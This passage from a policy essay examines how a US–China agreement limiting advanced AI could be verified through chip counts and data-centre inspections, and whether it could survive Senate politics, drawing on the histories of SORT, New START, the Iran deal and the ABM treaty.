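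Effective verification would let each government count the other's advanced chips, inspect its large data centres and find hidden ones. American companies would therefore have to admit Chinese inspectors. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, already thinks that dialogue alone would probably involve the theft of intellectual property, so he would worry more about Chinese officials inside American data centres. If inspectors discovered one secret Chinese data centre, the agreement would probably end, whatever else they had found.

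Senators have not always based their votes on how strict a treaty's verification is. SORT, which Bush signed, had no inspection system and relied on an older treaty's. John Kerry, then a senator, called SORT as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered, but nobody voted against it. New START, which Obama signed, had a newly negotiated system, which gave senators more to examine and attack. Senators trusted Bush and doubted Obama, so a president known as a dove would also need a respected hawk to say that the inspections work.

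A president could most easily defend a first agreement that kept dangerous models from terrorists and let each side verify that the other was complying. These two arguments for it support each other, and neither requires a Chinese leader to admit defeat.

### Would the limits outlast the president?

A president who can't get 67 senators to approve a treaty can sign an executive agreement, which needs no Senate vote. Kreps and colleagues expect Democrats to be drawn to this route as the parties move further apart. Obama took this route with Iran in 2015. That March, during the talks, Cotton and 46 other Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders warning that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal and began restoring sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was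 keeping to the limits.

Chinese negotiators know this history. If they expect an American promise to last only until the next election, they will offer less for it, ask for their benefits early and avoid steps they can't reverse. A president who bypasses the Senate to make a deal easier at home may therefore get worse terms from China.

Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary law. Nixon got part of SALT I approved this way, by 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House. Today such a law would need a majority in the House and, under the Senate's debating rules, usually 60 senators. With 54 Democrats in favour, the president would need 6 Republicans instead of the 13 needed for a treaty. A later president could enforce the law half-heartedly but could not repeal it without Congress.

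Even a treaty can end quickly. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences, which the Senate had approved by 88 votes to 2 thirty years earlier. Formal approval protects an agreement less than defenders in both parties do. No Republican senator had supported the Iran deal, so Trump embarrassed none of them by leaving it. Thirteen Republican votes for AI limits would be hard to get, but with them, a Republican successor would have to explain abandoning the limits to senators who had defended them.
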